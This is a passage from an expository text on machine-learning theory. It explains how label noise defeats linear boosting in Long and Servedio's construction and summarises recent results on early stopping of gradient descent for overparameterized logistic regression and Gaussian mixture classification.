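A positive coefficient on h₁ alone would classify every point correctly. But the loss is lowest at coefficients of about 1.27 and 2.01, which misclassify the 20 copies of the last point.

With one label in ten flipped, the loss at any single point is lowest when its score is ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The loss on the first point keeps the coefficient of h₁ close to this value, because a much larger score would greatly increase the loss on its mislabelled copy. The other points then have scores of only about 0.06. Increasing the coefficient of h₂ raises the second point's score five times as fast as it lowers the third's. The total loss keeps falling until the coefficient of h₂ exceeds that of h₁, and the third point then has a negative score. Without flipped labels, the coefficient of h₁ can grow without limit, and the loss can approach zero with every point classified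 correctly.

Boosting picks h₁ first on these data, so stopping after one round would work. Long and Servedio also construct data sets on which neither early stopping nor limiting the l1 norm helps.

In 2022, Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Robert Williamson argued that the failure comes from the restriction to linear combinations of the two weak classifiers, not from the convex loss or the boosting algorithm, which many researchers had blamed. A decision tree can put the three kinds of point in separate leaves. Minimising the same exponential loss then gives every leaf a score of 1.10, which has the correct sign because each leaf contains many copies of the same point and the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. A tree that gives each mislabelled example its own leaf would reproduce the noise.

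### Stopping before the limit

Gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction only in the limit, so a user can stop it earlier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares stopping early with continuing toward that limit, for labels drawn from a logistic model and normally distributed features whose variances may differ. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the loss and the error on new data were lowest partway through training.

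If training continues forever, the logistic loss on new data tends to infinity, as the validation loss does in Soudry and colleagues' analysis. If training is stopped at the right time, the loss approaches its lowest possible value as m grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. This holds even if there are always more features than examples.

Part of the proof is short. For small enough step sizes η and any vector u, gradient descent from w = 0 satisfies

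loss(w) + ‖w − u‖₂²/(2ηt) ≤ loss(u) + ‖u‖₂²/(2ηt)

after t steps, where the loss is the average over the training set. Set u = w\* and stop as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of w\*. The inequality then limits the length of w to about 2‖w\*‖₂, much as in Shamir's argument. Standard bounds for short weight vectors limit the stopped classifier's loss on new data.

The same inequality links early stopping to explicit regularisation. After t steps, w is within 45 degrees of the minimiser of the loss plus the penalty ‖w‖₂²/(2ηt), and their lengths differ by a factor of less than 3.5.

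Rescaling the final classifier would correct its overconfidence but not its classification errors. Wu and colleagues prove that if p is about m ln m and few features matter, every separator's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least order 1/√ln m. Ignoring constants, reducing this excess to 0.1 takes about 10⁴³ examples. If the variance of feature i is 1/i² and w\* has a fixed length, their bound on the excess with early stopping is of order m^(−1/3), so about 1,000 examples are enough to reach 0.1.

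Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, study a model in which the points in each class are normally distributed and a fixed share of the labels are flipped. If the variances again fall like 1/i², early stopping has excess error of order m^(−2/3), and no method can improve on this order in the worst case. Separators have excess error of at least order 1/ln m when p is about m ln m. With 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.002 and 0.11, ignoring constants.

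In both papers, the stopping time depends on w\*, which a user doesn't know. Buna and colleagues, for example, stop when the length of w reaches 4‖w\*‖₂. The theorems therefore show that a good stopping time exists, but not how to find it from the data.

These results also don't show that training to the limit is always harmful. The general lower bound for separators is of order m/p, which is only 1/m when p = m². The case against training to the limit is strongest when the labels are noisy and the features outnumber the examples only moderately. With far more features, some separators do almost as well as any method, as Donhauser and colleagues found for l_q margins.

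The evidence for boosting is similar. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), an earlier conclusion that boosting doesn't need early stopping came from experiments on data with almost no noise. With noisy labels, early stopping combined with shrinkage reduced the excess error to a fifth of its value without stopping.

The choice of norm still matters with early stopping. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) considers methods, such as gradient descent from w = 0, that behave the same way if we rotate the feature space. These methods don't favour vectors with few nonzero weights. When m is at least of order p and only s features matter, their excess logistic loss is at least of order p/m even with early stopping, while a method biased towards sparsity reaches order (s ln p)/m. With 100,000 examples, 1,000 features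 and s = 5, p/m is 0.01 and (s ln p)/m is about 0.0003.
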